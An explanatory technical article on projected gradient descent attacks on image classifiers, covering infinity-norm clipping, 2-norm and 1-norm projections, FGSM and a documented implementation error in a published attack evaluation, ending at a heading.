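# Projected gradient descent under an infinity-norm limit: bounding each pixel in adversarial attacks on images

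## Adversarial images and the two ways of measuring a change

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed, within a stated limit, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The best-known examples are photographs. An attacker adds a faint pattern to a picture that a classifier labels correctly, and the classifier then gives it a different label, although a person would still see the same object. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a standard method for finding such a pattern.

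The limit has to be a number, so the attacker needs a way to measure the size of a change. Most research uses one of two measures. The infinity norm is the largest change to any single number in the image, and the 2-norm is the ordinary straight-line distance between the old image and the new one. The choice affects how PGD runs and which changes it can make.

### Images, loss and gradient

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, with one number per pixel for a greyscale picture and three for a colour picture (red, green and blue). Much of this research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each photograph is 32 × 32 pixels, so it has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 pixel values. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, a common size for larger classifiers, has 150,528. Some researchers write the valid range of each pixel value as 0 to 255 and others as 0 to 1. A change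 of 8 on the first scale is a change of 8/255, or about 0.031, on the second, so a limit on the change needs to be given with its scale.

The classifier turns this list into a probability for each class. The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the result is. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the true class (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016, *Adversarial examples in the physical world*). The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9, and about 4.6 when it is 0.01. Developers train a model by adjusting its internal weights to lower the loss, while an attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image to raise it.

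The gradient of the loss with respect to the image shows which way to adjust each pixel value. It has one entry per pixel value, which is the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. Backpropagation, which developers already use in training, computes all the entries in one backward pass. This requires full access to the model, which researchers call the white-box setting. Few real attackers have that much access, but Biggio and Roli (2017), in their survey *Wild Patterns*, defend the assumption as a way to evaluate security in the worst case.

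### Two formulations of the attack

Let x be the original image, y its correct label, and δ (delta) the perturbation, meaning the list of changes that the attacker adds to x. With L for the loss and ‖δ‖ for the size of the perturbation under the chosen norm, the attacker's problem is:

maximise L(x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, keeping every pixel value of x + δ in the valid range.

The number ε (epsilon) is the budget. The allowed set contains every image x + δ that meets both conditions. PGD searches this set for the image with the highest loss for the correct class. You and Lee (2025) note in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* that this problem is nonconvex, so gradient methods only approximate the best answer. A high loss does not guarantee a wrong label, and if the budget is small enough, the model may classify every image in the allowed set correctly. A targeted version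 of the attack instead lowers the loss for one chosen wrong class.

The other common formulation turns the size of the perturbation from a limit into the thing to find:

minimise ‖δ‖ over all δ for which the model's label for x + δ differs from y, again within the valid range.

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of 102 attack implementations, sorts gradient-based attacks into two families, fixed-budget and minimum-norm. Results for fixed-budget attacks show how many images can be misclassified with changes no larger than ε, while results for minimum-norm attacks show how large a change the attack had to make to each image.

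Biggio and Roli argue that adversarial examples need not be minimally perturbed. The smallest successful perturbation is useful for measuring how sensitive a model is, but it leaves the image barely across the boundary between two classes, where a slight adjustment to the model would undo the attack. An attacker trying to fool a system would use the whole perturbation budget to make the model misclassify the image with high confidence. This seems right for security testing, where it favours the fixed-budget formulation.

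### The norms

The same perturbation has a different size under each norm. Take an image with only four pixel values, on the 0 to 255 scale, and the perturbation (2, −4, 0, 4):

| Measure | Definition | Size of (2, −4, 0, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Infinity norm, ‖δ‖∞ | largest absolute change | 4 |
| 2-norm, ‖δ‖₂ | square root of the sum of squared changes | √(4 + 16 + 0 + 16) = 6 |
| 1-norm, ‖δ‖₁ | sum of absolute changes | 10 |
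| "0-norm" | number of changed values | 3 |

The last of these is a count and only loosely a norm, since doubling every change does not change the count. For colour images, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) counts pixels instead of pixel values, so a pixel counts once if any of its three colour values differs.

The perturbations (3, 3, 3, 3) and (6, 0, 0, 0) also have a 2-norm of 6. A 2-norm limit of 6 therefore lets the attacker spread the change evenly or put all of it into one value. An infinity-norm limit of 4 lets each value change by up to 4 regardless of the others, so it allows (4, 4, 4, 4) but not (6, 0, 0, 0).

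An image with two pixel values can be drawn as a point on a plane, and the images an attack is allowed to produce form a shape around it. An infinity-norm budget of ε gives a square with sides of length 2ε, centred on the original image. A 2-norm budget of ε gives a disc of radius ε with the same centre. The disc touches the middle of each side of the square but leaves out the corners, where both values change by the full ε. If the original lies near the edge of the valid range of pixel values, that edge cuts off part of either shape.

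You and Lee explain the infinity norm's popularity by this nesting, since for the same ε the norm permits the widest range of perturbations. This is mathematically correct, but researchers do not normally give the two norms the same ε. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind a widely used public ranking of robust models, sets the CIFAR-10 budgets at 8/255 for the infinity norm and 0.5 for the 2-norm, both on the 0 to 1 scale. With values that far apart, the picture of a disc inside a square no longer shows which limit is looser.

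Limiting the 1-norm of a change, or the number of pixels changed, leads to sparse attacks, which alter a few pixels strongly. Biggio and Roli compare the look of a 1-norm attack to salt-and-pepper noise. Attacks under the 2-norm and the infinity norm usually alter nearly all pixels slightly.

### Projected gradient descent in outline

PGD searches the allowed set in small moves. It starts from the original image or from a random point in the allowed set, and then repeats a short loop:

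1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
2. Take a small step that should raise the loss.
3. If the step has led out of the allowed set, replace the image with the nearest point inside the set.

The third step, projection, moves the image to the nearest allowed point, measured by ordinary straight-line distance whichever norm sets the limit. Under the infinity norm, this means clipping each pixel value separately, while under the 2-norm it means shrinking the perturbation as a whole, ignoring the valid range of pixel values. The method is called "descent" because optimisation usually aims to make something small. The attacker increases the loss, which is the same as descending its negative.

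In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues made PGD the reference attack in this field. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they ran 40 steps of 0.01 with an infinity-norm budget of 0.3 on the 0 to 1 scale. For training on CIFAR-10, they used 7 steps of 2 with a budget of 8 on the 0 to 255 scale. In both cases the steps add up to more than the budget (0.4 against 0.3, and 14 against 8), so a pixel value that keeps moving in one direction from its original level will reach the limit before the run ends.

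Because PGD could get stuck on a poor local peak, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The peaks it found were far apart but had similar loss values, with no outliers. From these experiments, they conjectured that other attacks relying only on gradients would not do much better than PGD, though they acknowledged that isolated higher peaks might exist where such methods rarely reach.

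The projected gradient descent loop was in use before it became well known. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) set a maximum distance, stepped along the gradient and projected the result back whenever it went too far. Their main target was software that detects malicious PDF files, but they also demonstrated the attack on handwritten digits. Kurakin and colleagues later used a version for photographs that clips the pixel values after every step.

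### Adversarial training and robust accuracy

The same attack can serve as part of a defence. In adversarial training, developers attack the training images afresh as training proceeds and teach the model the correct labels for the attacked versions. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as one problem with two layers:

minimise over the weights θ: the average, over images x with labels y, of the maximum over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y).

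The inner maximum is the attacker's problem from above, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the images the attacker finds. The norm determines which δ are allowed, so the choice of norm also determines what the model learns to resist. The method takes a lot of computation because seven PGD steps require seven gradient computations before each weight update, so some researchers later tried to use only one.

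In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) trained on images from a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes every pixel value by the full amount the limit allows. On MNIST, this cut the error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. But Mądry and colleagues later found that when the limit was large, networks trained this way overfitted to the one-step attack and had no robustness against projected gradient descent.

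Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack. One of the CIFAR-10 networks that Mądry and colleagues trained with PGD got 87.3% of unaltered test images right. Under attacks with an infinity-norm budget of 8 on the 0 to 255 scale, it got 56.1% right against FGSM, 50.0% against PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% against PGD with 20. Only the attack improved between these measurements, so a measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true figure, which is the share of images that the model classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. Croce and colleagues point out that computing the true figure is intractable in general.

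Reporting robust accuracy at a single budget can also mislead. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) argue for reporting it as a curve over all budgets. Minimum-norm attacks make this easy because they estimate the smallest successful perturbation for each image, and robust accuracy at any ε is then the share of images whose estimate exceeds ε. The curves of two models can cross, so their ranking can depend on the budget. When they moved the 2-norm budget away from the usual reference value on CIFAR-10, 17 defences shifted by at least five places in the ranking.

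### Which norm researchers have used

The earliest attacks on classifiers, in 2004, targeted spam filters. They altered text rather than pixels, so their natural limit was the number of words a spammer could change while keeping the message readable.

The first adversarial attacks on images measured changes with the 2-norm. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They looked for the perturbation of smallest 2-norm that would give an image a chosen wrong label, while keeping all pixel values between 0 and 1. They were studying how smoothly a network responds to small changes in its input, and the 2-norm, or straight-line distance, was an obvious way to measure those changes. In *DeepFool*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) defined an adversarial perturbation as the smallest one, in the 2-norm,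 that changes the label. Their algorithm treats the classifier as roughly linear near the current image, moves to the nearest class boundary and repeats until the label changes. The paper also gives formulas for other norms, including the infinity norm.

Carlini and Wagner built separate attacks for the 2-norm, the infinity norm and the count of changed pixels, because earlier papers had used all three. They declined to judge which was best and noted that none perfectly measures what people perceive.

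Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the infinity norm to adversarial attacks in 2014. They argued that because digital images often store 8 bits per pixel value, and so discard any detail finer than 1/255 of the range, a classifier should not react to a perturbation if every entry in it is smaller than that. The infinity norm expresses this condition because it limits the change to each pixel value separately. Kurakin and colleagues kept the norm for their repeated version of the attack. Mądry and colleagues used it for most of their experiments, although they also tested their networks against 2-norm attacks. Mądry and colleagues also released their trained models, and Croce and colleagues report that by 2020 it was common to test new infinity-norm attacks on them.

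The 2-norm and the infinity norm are both standard. The 2-norm is ordinary distance, and the first papers on images used it. The RobustBench project started with these two norms because they are the most studied, and Croce and colleagues note that the infinity norm has received particular attention. On CIFAR-10, each norm has its own leaderboard. For ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, Croce and colleagues give an infinity-norm budget of 4/255 on the 0 to 1 scale.

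Recent work still draws on both ways of measuring a change. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025), a study of neural networks as models of the brain, applies infinity-norm and 2-norm attacks to images of the same size. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) reviews FGSM, PGD and the Carlini and Wagner attack together as white-box methods. Sparse attacks have received less attention, and Scionis and colleagues criticize the available benchmarks for leaving them out.

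## Why an infinity-norm limit becomes a separate limit on each pixel

Every PGD step ends with a projection onto the allowed set. Let δ be the perturbation after the gradient step and δ′ the perturbation that replaces it. If we ignore the valid range of pixel values for now, the projection solves this problem:

minimise (δ′₁ − δ₁)² + (δ′₂ − δ₂)² + … + (δ′ₙ − δₙ)² over all δ′ with ‖δ′‖ ≤ ε,

where n is the number of pixel values. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, use this definition for the infinity norm, the 2-norm and the 1-norm alike. Only the limit changes from one norm to another.

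### Clipping under the infinity norm

The largest absolute entry of δ′ is at most ε exactly when every entry is, so one limit on the norm is the same as n limits on single numbers:

−ε ≤ δ′ᵢ ≤ ε for every i from 1 to n.

Each of these conditions involves one pixel value and no other. The squared distance has the same structure, because it is a sum in which each term involves one pixel value. A sum of terms with no variables in common is smallest when each term is as small as it can be. The problem with n unknowns therefore splits into n problems with one unknown each: find the number between −ε and ε that is closest to δᵢ. If δᵢ already lies in that interval, the answer is δᵢ itself. Otherwise it is the nearer end of the interval:

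δ′ᵢ = min(ε, max(−ε, δᵢ)).

Projection under an infinity-norm limit clips each color value in the image separately. For a CIFAR-10 image, this means 3,072 independent problems, which a program can solve in any order or all at once.

Clipping changes each entry only as much as needed to meet the limit, so the result is also a nearest allowed point in the infinity norm, though it may not be the only one. For example, with ε = 0.03 and δ = (0.05, 0.04), the points (0.03, 0.03) and (0.03, 0.02) are both at infinity-norm distance 0.02 from δ. Only (0.03, 0.03) is nearest in straight-line distance.

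### Rescaling under the 2-norm

Under the 2-norm, the limit is (δ′₁)² + … + (δ′ₙ)² ≤ ε². The distance still splits into one term per pixel value, but the limit can't be split into a separate limit on each value. Whether the first value may change by 0.03 depends on how much all the others change.

The solution comes from geometry. The perturbations within the limit form a ball of radius ε, with the original image (zero perturbation) at its centre. Suppose δ lies outside the ball. By the triangle inequality, every point of the ball is at least ‖δ‖₂ − ε away from δ. Multiplying δ by ε/‖δ‖₂ gives a point on the surface of the ball, on the straight line between δ and the centre, and its distance from δ is exactly ‖δ‖₂ − ε. No point of the ball can be closer, so the projection is:

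δ′ = δ · ε/‖δ‖₂ if ‖δ‖₂ > ε, and δ′ = δ otherwise.

Rescaling is hardly more work than clipping. A program adds up the squares, takes one square root and multiplies every entry by the same factor. Both projections take time proportional to the number of pixel values, which is negligible compared with the time needed to compute the gradient through a large network, so the infinity norm does not make PGD noticeably faster. Its advantage is that the new value of δᵢ depends only on δᵢ and ε, whereas with rescaling it depends on every entry.

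### A common threshold under the 1-norm

Under the 1-norm, the absolute changes must add up to at most ε. If they add up to more, the projection reduces the total to ε while moving δ as little as possible. Reducing the size of one entry by t adds t² to the squared distance, so two cuts of 1 (which add 2) are better than one cut of 2 (which adds 4). The projection therefore shrinks every entry toward zero by the same amount η, except that entries with absolute value below η stop at zero.

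Maini and colleagues give the standard method for finding η, which sorts the entries by size. Take the perturbation (2, −4, 0, 4) from the table of norms above, with a 1-norm budget of 3. The sorted sizes are 4, 4, 2 and 0. If only the two largest stay nonzero, their total must fall from 8 to 3, so η = (8 − 3)/2 = 2.5. If the three largest stayed nonzero, η would be (10 − 3)/3 ≈ 2.33, but the third entry's size is only 2, so it would become zero. The threshold is therefore 2.5, and the result is (0, −1.5, 0, 1.5). Setting entries to zero in this way is one reason 1-norm attacks leave many pixels unchanged.

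For a limit on the number of changed values, the projection keeps the largest entries and sets the rest to zero.

The table applies all four rules to this perturbation, and then to one that differs only in its last entry:

| Limit | Projection of (2, −4, 0, 4) | Projection of (2, −4, 0, 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Infinity norm at most 3 | (2, −3, 0, 3) | (2, −3, 0, 3) |
| 2-norm at most 3 | (1, −2, 0, 2) | (0.65, −1.31, 0, 2.62) |
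| 1-norm at most 3 | (0, −1.5, 0, 1.5) | (0, 0, 0, 3) |
| At most 2 changed values | (0, −4, 0, 4) | (0, −4, 0, 8) |

Under the infinity norm, doubling the last entry doesn't change the result. Under the 2-norm, it reduces the first two entries by about a third, and under the 1-norm, it sets the second entry to zero. The last row, which limits the number of changes, shows no such effect in this example, but each entry's result still depends on the others. If the first entry had grown to 8 instead, it would have replaced one of the two entries that were kept.

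Among these limits, only the infinity norm gives a box with sides parallel to the axes, so the problem splits into a separate one for each pixel value. For two pixel values, the 1-norm limit is also a square, but its sides run diagonally, so how much one value can change depends on how much the other changes.

### Adding the valid range

The attacked image must also keep its pixel values between 0 and 1. For a pixel value xᵢ, this means −xᵢ ≤ δ′ᵢ ≤ 1 − xᵢ, which is again one interval per pixel value. The infinity-norm limit supplies the interval from −ε to ε. Both intervals contain zero, because the original image is valid, so they overlap in a single interval:

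max(−ε, −xᵢ) ≤ δ′ᵢ ≤ min(ε, 1 − xᵢ).

The earlier argument then applies unchanged, so clipping once to this interval gives the nearest allowed point. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023) prove this in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* and show that clipping twice, to the budget and to the valid range in either order, gives the same result.

Kurakin and colleagues wrote the combined clip as one formula on the 0 to 255 scale. With X for the original pixel value and X′ for its value after the gradient step, the new value is:

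min(255, X + ε, max(0, X − ε, X′)).

Suppose X = 250 and ε = 8. The budget alone would allow values from 242 to 258, but the valid range reduces this to 242 to 255. A step to 260 is therefore clipped to 255, and a step to 239 is clipped to 242, whatever the values of the other pixels.

The valid range is harder to handle under the 2-norm, because the allowed set is the part of the budget's ball that lies inside the box of valid pixel values. Two obvious shortcuts are to rescale the change and then clip to the valid range, or to clip first and then rescale. Liang and colleagues prove that both always give an allowed point. Clipping after rescaling can only move entries of the change towards zero, so the norm stays at most ε. Rescaling after clipping only shrinks a change that already keeps every pixel in the valid range, so the pixels stay in range. But neither shortcut always gives the nearest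 allowed point.

In their tests, clipping first came much closer to the true projection. The version of PGD in AutoAttack, a widely used package of attacks, also clips first. CleverHans, another library of attacks, applies the norm limit before clipping to the valid range, whichever norm the user has chosen. *Targeted perturbations*, the study of brain models mentioned earlier, also rescales before it clips, and it clips to the valid range only once, after the last step.

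An exact projection does exist. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, derive it with a Lagrange multiplier, a number λ that enforces the budget. First clip δ to the valid range. If the result is within the budget, it is the answer. Otherwise the answer has this form:

δ′ᵢ = δᵢ/(1 + λ), clipped to the interval from −xᵢ to 1 − xᵢ.

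All pixel values share the same λ, which must be just large enough to bring the 2-norm of the result down to ε. A program can find it by bisection, starting from the interval between 0 and ‖δ‖₂/ε − 1 and repeatedly keeping the half that contains the solution. The search takes little computation, but it involves every pixel value, whereas the infinity norm needs only one clip.

### A worked example

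Take an image with four pixel values on the 0 to 1 scale, and a perturbation that a gradient step has just produced:

x = (0.50, 0.98, 0.10, 0.30)
δ = (0.05, 0.04, −0.02, 0.01)

The second pixel value is almost at its maximum and can rise by only 0.02. The other three requested changes are all valid.

An infinity-norm budget of 0.03 reduces the first change to 0.03, and the valid range reduces the second to 0.02. The other two stay the same. The exact result is (0.03, 0.02, −0.02, 0.01).

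With a 2-norm budget of 0.05, the perturbation is too large, since its norm is √0.0046 ≈ 0.068. The three methods give different answers:

| Method | Result | 2-norm of result | Distance from δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescale, then clip | (0.037, 0.020, −0.015, 0.007) | 0.045 | 0.0246 |
| Clip, then rescale | (0.043, 0.017, −0.017, 0.009) | 0.050 | 0.0241 |
| Exact projection | (0.042, 0.020, −0.017, 0.008) | 0.050 | 0.0219 |

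If we rescale before clipping, we multiply every entry by 0.05/0.068 ≈ 0.74, which would be right if the second pixel value could rise by 0.029. Clipping then cuts that change to 0.02, but the other three entries were already scaled down to allow for the larger change, so about a tenth of the budget goes unused. Clipping first uses the full budget, but rescaling then reduces the second change to 0.017, whereas the exact answer keeps it at 0.02.

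We can find the exact answer by hand by fixing the second change at 0.02. This uses 0.0004 of the squared budget of 0.0025 and leaves 0.0021 for the other three changes. Their squares sum to 0.0030, so each must be multiplied by √(0.0021/0.0030) ≈ 0.84. The second change would still exceed 0.02 if multiplied by the same factor, which confirms that it belongs at its limit.

### Where the shortcut weakens attacks

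The same problem arises under the 1-norm. In *Mind the Box*, Croce and Hein (2021) measured its effect on attacks. They found that two earlier versions of PGD for the 1-norm, including the one by Maini and colleagues, first projected onto the 1-norm limit and then clipped to the valid range. They proved that the perturbation this produces never has a larger 1-norm than the exact projection, and has a strictly smaller one under fairly weak conditions, so in effect the shortcut keeps the attack away from part of the allowed set.

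The four-value example shows this too. With a 1-norm budget of 0.08, the common threshold is 0.01, which gives (0.04, 0.03, −0.01, 0). Clipping the second change to 0.02 reduces the 1-norm to 0.07. The exact projection uses a smaller threshold of about 0.0067 and gives roughly (0.043, 0.02, −0.013, 0.003), which has a 1-norm of 0.08. The shortcut sets the fourth change to zero even though 0.01 of the budget is unused.

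Croce and Hein showed that a program can compute the exact projection in time proportional to n log n, the same as for the 1-norm limit without the valid range. Wang and colleagues had already derived the form of the solution, but Croce and Hein learned of that work only after their own paper had been accepted for publication. Croce and Hein ran three kinds of 1-norm attack on two CIFAR-10 models, each with the exact projection and with the shortcut. The exact projection raised the loss and lowered robust accuracy in almost all cases. It improved their own attack a lot and the two older ones slightly.

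This doesn't show that 2-norm attacks suffer as much. Croce and Hein note that the valid range matters most under the 1-norm because its usual budget, 12 on CIFAR-10, is so much larger than those for the other two norms. A single pixel value can't change by more than 1, so an attack with a 1-norm budget of 12 constantly reaches the edge of the valid range. With the usual 2-norm budget of 0.5, this happens only for pixel values already fairly close to black or white. The shortcut is probably a minor flaw in 2-norm attacks, though it is easy to avoid.

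Most other ways of measuring a change have no projection formula. These include distances based on a neural network's internal features, which are meant to track what people see. Liang and colleagues note that existing PGD methods do not apply in such cases, so they use a general-purpose solver for constrained problems instead. Researchers may have stayed with so few norms partly because projection is easy for them.

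### Shrinking the whole perturbation instead

A perturbation that exceeds an infinity-norm limit can be brought within it either by clipping or by multiplying the whole perturbation by ε/‖δ‖∞, which reduces its largest entry to ε. The second method resembles the 2-norm rule, but it isn't the projection for the infinity norm because it also shrinks entries that were already small enough.

In the worked example, with ε = 0.03, this rule multiplies every change by 0.6. After a clip to the valid range, the result is (0.03, 0.02, −0.012, 0.006), whereas clipping alone left the last two changes at −0.02 and 0.01. The rule brings back the dependence between pixels that the infinity norm had removed, and the reductions can add up over many steps. With a budget of 8 and steps of 2 on the 0 to 255 scale, a step may take a pixel value that has already changed by 8 to a change of 10. Shrinking the whole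 perturbation then cuts every change by a fifth, so a change of 4 elsewhere in the image becomes 3.2, and the same can happen at the next step.

Shrinking makes sense if the attacker may use only certain patterns of change. Suppose an image has two pixel values and the perturbation must be a multiple of (1, 2). A step has produced (0.02, 0.04), and the budget is 0.03. Clipping gives (0.02, 0.03), which is no longer a multiple of (1, 2). Shrinking gives (0.015, 0.03), the nearest multiple of (1, 2) within the budget.

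With several patterns to combine, shrinking still gives an allowed perturbation, but finding the nearest one again can't be done one pixel at a time. If the attacker is only restricted to certain pixels, however, such as those in one corner of the image, the perturbation is zero everywhere else, and clipping it at the permitted pixels still gives the nearest allowed perturbation. So the infinity-norm limit splits into separate limits only if the attacker can change pixel values separately.

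### Colour channels on different scales

Many classifiers take pixel values between 0 and 1 and first normalise each colour channel by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. The standard deviation measures how widely the channel's values spread. An attack on the normalised values must also divide its limit for each channel by that channel's standard deviation. With standard deviations of 0.25 for red and 0.20 for blue, an original limit of 0.03 becomes 0.03/0.25 = 0.12 for red and 0.03/0.20 = 0.15 for blue.

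The allowed set is then a box with unequal sides, so clipping each value to its own interval still gives the exact projection. The valid range can be converted in the same way. *Targeted perturbations* describes its infinity-norm attack with a separate limit for each channel. The same reasoning would apply to limits that vary from pixel to pixel.

The projection is also the same whether "nearest" is measured on the original or the normalised scale, because a value past the upper end of its interval returns to that end on either scale. The choice of scale does matter under the 2-norm, because normalising stretches the channels by different factors and turns the ball into an ellipsoid. Simple rescaling does not in general find the nearest point of that ellipsoid in normalised distance, so the easiest solution is to convert back to the original scale before projecting.

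A programmer might mistakenly use one limit for all the normalised channels. Applying 0.12 to both colours in the example would allow a change of 0.03 in red but only 0.024 in blue, so the attack would be weaker than its stated budget.

### Rounding to whole pixel levels

Attack programs often compute fractional pixel values, so saving the attacked image to a file with whole levels from 0 to 255 requires rounding. If ε is a whole number of levels and the original image came from such a file, rounding cannot break the infinity-norm limit. Each pixel's allowed interval starts and ends at whole numbers, and rounding to the nearest whole number never moves a value past either end.

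If ε is not a whole number of levels, rounding can push a change over the limit. Maini and colleagues use a budget of 0.03 on CIFAR-10, which is 7.65 levels, so an increase of 7.65 would round to 8. Limiting each change to 7 whole levels prevents this, and a program can still apply that limit to each pixel value separately. Kurakin and colleagues avoided the problem by working in whole numbers. They changed pixel values by one level per step and, with a budget of 8, took 10 steps, enough to reach the limit and still make a few corrections.

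Under a 2-norm limit, rounding pixel values to whole numbers has no simple fix like the one for the infinity norm. If every value changes by 2.6 levels, rounding turns each change into 3 and raises the norm by about 15%. Rounding every value towards the original image would keep the norm within the limit but leave part of the allowed change unused. Finding the nearest whole-number image within the limit is harder because whether one change can round up depends on how all the others have been rounded.

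Even if the file is never saved, subtracting and re-adding the perturbation can introduce a much smaller numerical error, which is why the CleverHans code repeats its clip to the valid range. A check on the finished images should therefore allow a small tolerance.

### Measuring the limit from the wrong image

The clip formula works only if X is the original image throughout the attack. In one case, a mistake on this point led to a false result about a published defence.

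Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan developed the "ensemble everything everywhere" defence, which feeds a classifier several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions and combines predictions from different layers of the network. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) tested it with an infinity-norm budget of 8/255 in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. The first version of the paper reported robust accuracy close to zero.

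Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, traced this result to a programming error. The attack ran PGD in up to 20 rounds. Within each round, the code correctly took a step, subtracted the round's starting image, clipped the difference to 8/255 and added it back to the starting image. But each new round used the previous round's output as its starting image. A pixel value that began at 100 could therefore rise to 108 in the first round, 116 in the second and 124 in the third, even though each round changed it by no more than 8.

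When Fort re-ran the code, the largest change was 8/255 after one round, about 15.8/255 after two, 23.6/255 after three and 30.5/255 after four. Over 20 rounds, the change could reach 160/255, which is 20 times the stated limit of 8/255. One attacked image that Fort shows has a change of about 83/255, and its noise is easy to see.

Fort co-created the defence, so he had an interest in the outcome, but the error is not in dispute. Zhang agreed with the diagnosis by email in December 2024, and Florian Tramèr, the senior researcher on the attack, publicly acknowledged the mistake two days later. In their revised report, Zhang and colleagues correct the results and thank Fort for finding the bug.

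The corrected attack still reduced robust accuracy to 11% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, using 100 test images from each. Under AutoAttack, the figures had been 62% and 48%. Fort reports a preliminary robust accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100 under attacks that kept to the limit, but for a stronger version of the model, so the two results are not directly comparable. The original claim of almost no robustness was therefore wrong, but the defence was much less robust than AutoAttack had suggested.

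An attack may leave the allowed set as long as it returns before the end. Croce and Hein use this in one version of their 1-norm attack. It takes the first 30% of its steps with three times the budget, the next 30% with twice the budget and the last 40% with the real one, and it projects onto the smaller set at each change. All these sets surround the original image, so the final result is within the limit. Zhang and colleagues tried the same schedule under the infinity norm. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 16.4% to 15.3%, a smaller difference than the variation between their runs.

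Starting each round from the wrong image would also let the total change grow by up to ε per round under the 2-norm. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the attacked images to disk and testing them with a separate script that uses the original defence and data. For an infinity-norm limit, the script can check the largest absolute difference between the original and attacked images.

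## Why the attack moves by the sign of the gradient

Projection only corrects a step that has left the allowed set. The direction of the step is a separate choice, though the two are easy to confuse because the usual infinity-norm attack handles both one pixel value at a time. An attacker could add the raw gradient to the image and then clip, but Maini and colleagues note that attackers usually choose the step using the same norm that limits the perturbation. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) follows this convention. Its PGD steps go in the direction sign(g) under the infinity norm and g/‖g‖₂ under the 2-norm, where g is the gradient of the loss at the current image and sign(g) replaces each entry of g with 1, −1 or 0.

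### The best step for a linear loss

A small step v changes the loss by approximately g₁v₁ + g₂v₂ + … + gₙvₙ. Linearising the loss means treating this sum as exact. The best step is then the v that maximises the sum while ‖v‖ ≤ ε.

Under the infinity norm, every vᵢ must lie between −ε and ε. The term gᵢvᵢ can therefore be at most ε|gᵢ|, which it reaches when vᵢ is ε for a positive gᵢ and −ε for a negative one. No term restricts any other, so all of them can reach their maximum at once:

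v = ε · sign(g), with a gain of ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|) = ε‖g‖₁.

Under the 2-norm, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives g₁v₁ + … + gₙvₙ ≤ ‖g‖₂‖v‖₂ ≤ ε‖g‖₂. The two sides are equal when v has length ε and points the same way as g:

v = ε · g/‖g‖₂, with a gain of ε‖g‖₂.

Under the 1-norm, the best step puts the whole budget into the value with the largest gradient and gains ε‖g‖∞. In each case the gain is ε times a norm of the gradient, called the dual of the norm that limits the step. *Norm-Constrained Flows and Sign-Based Optimization* (2025) uses the same rule to derive methods for training models.

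Take the gradient g = (3, −4, 0, 12), whose 1-norm is 19, 2-norm 13 and infinity norm 12:

| Limit on the step | Best step | Gain in the linearised loss |
|---|---|---|
| Infinity norm at most 0.013 | (0.013, −0.013, 0, 0.013) | 0.247 |
| 2-norm at most 0.013 | (0.003, −0.004, 0, 0.012) | 0.169 |
| 1-norm at most 0.013 | (0, 0, 0, 0.013) | 0.156 |

The first gradient entry is only a quarter of the last, yet the infinity-norm step changes both pixel values by the full 0.013. Changing the first value less would not allow a larger change to the last, which is already at its own limit. The 2-norm limits all the changes combined, so the step makes the largest changes where the gradient is largest. The third pixel value has zero gradient, so changing it would not help the attack under any of the norms.

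The sign step belongs to a family of steps, one for each p-norm. The p-norm is the p-th root of the sum of the absolute changes raised to the power p. *Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators* (2025) gives the best step for a general p, in which the size of each change is proportional to |gᵢ| raised to the power 1/(p − 1). For p = 2, the power is 1, so the last value in the example changes four times as much as the first. For p = 4, the power is 1/3 and the ratio falls to about 1.6. As p grows towards infinity, the power falls to 0 and all the changes become equal in size, as in the sign step.

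### The fast gradient sign method

FGSM takes the best infinity-norm step once, using the whole budget:

attacked image = x + ε · sign(g).

Goodfellow and colleagues derived this formula by linearising the loss. It needs only one gradient computation. Carlini and Wagner point out that it was designed to be fast rather than to find the smallest successful change.

For logistic regression, which classifies an image by a weighted sum of its pixel values, FGSM gives the most damaging perturbation within the infinity-norm limit. The loss always rises as the weighted sum moves towards the wrong class, so the best direction to move each pixel value never changes. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on unaltered images and 99% under FGSM with a limit of 0.25 on the 0 to 1 scale.

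For a neural network, the formula is only an approximation, but an attack using it made one of Goodfellow and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks misclassify 87% of images. Random changes are far less effective because the terms gᵢvᵢ tend to cancel out. When the researchers trained an MNIST network on images with random changes of +ε or −ε to each pixel value, it still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples, almost as many as a network with no such training.

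### From one step to projected gradient descent

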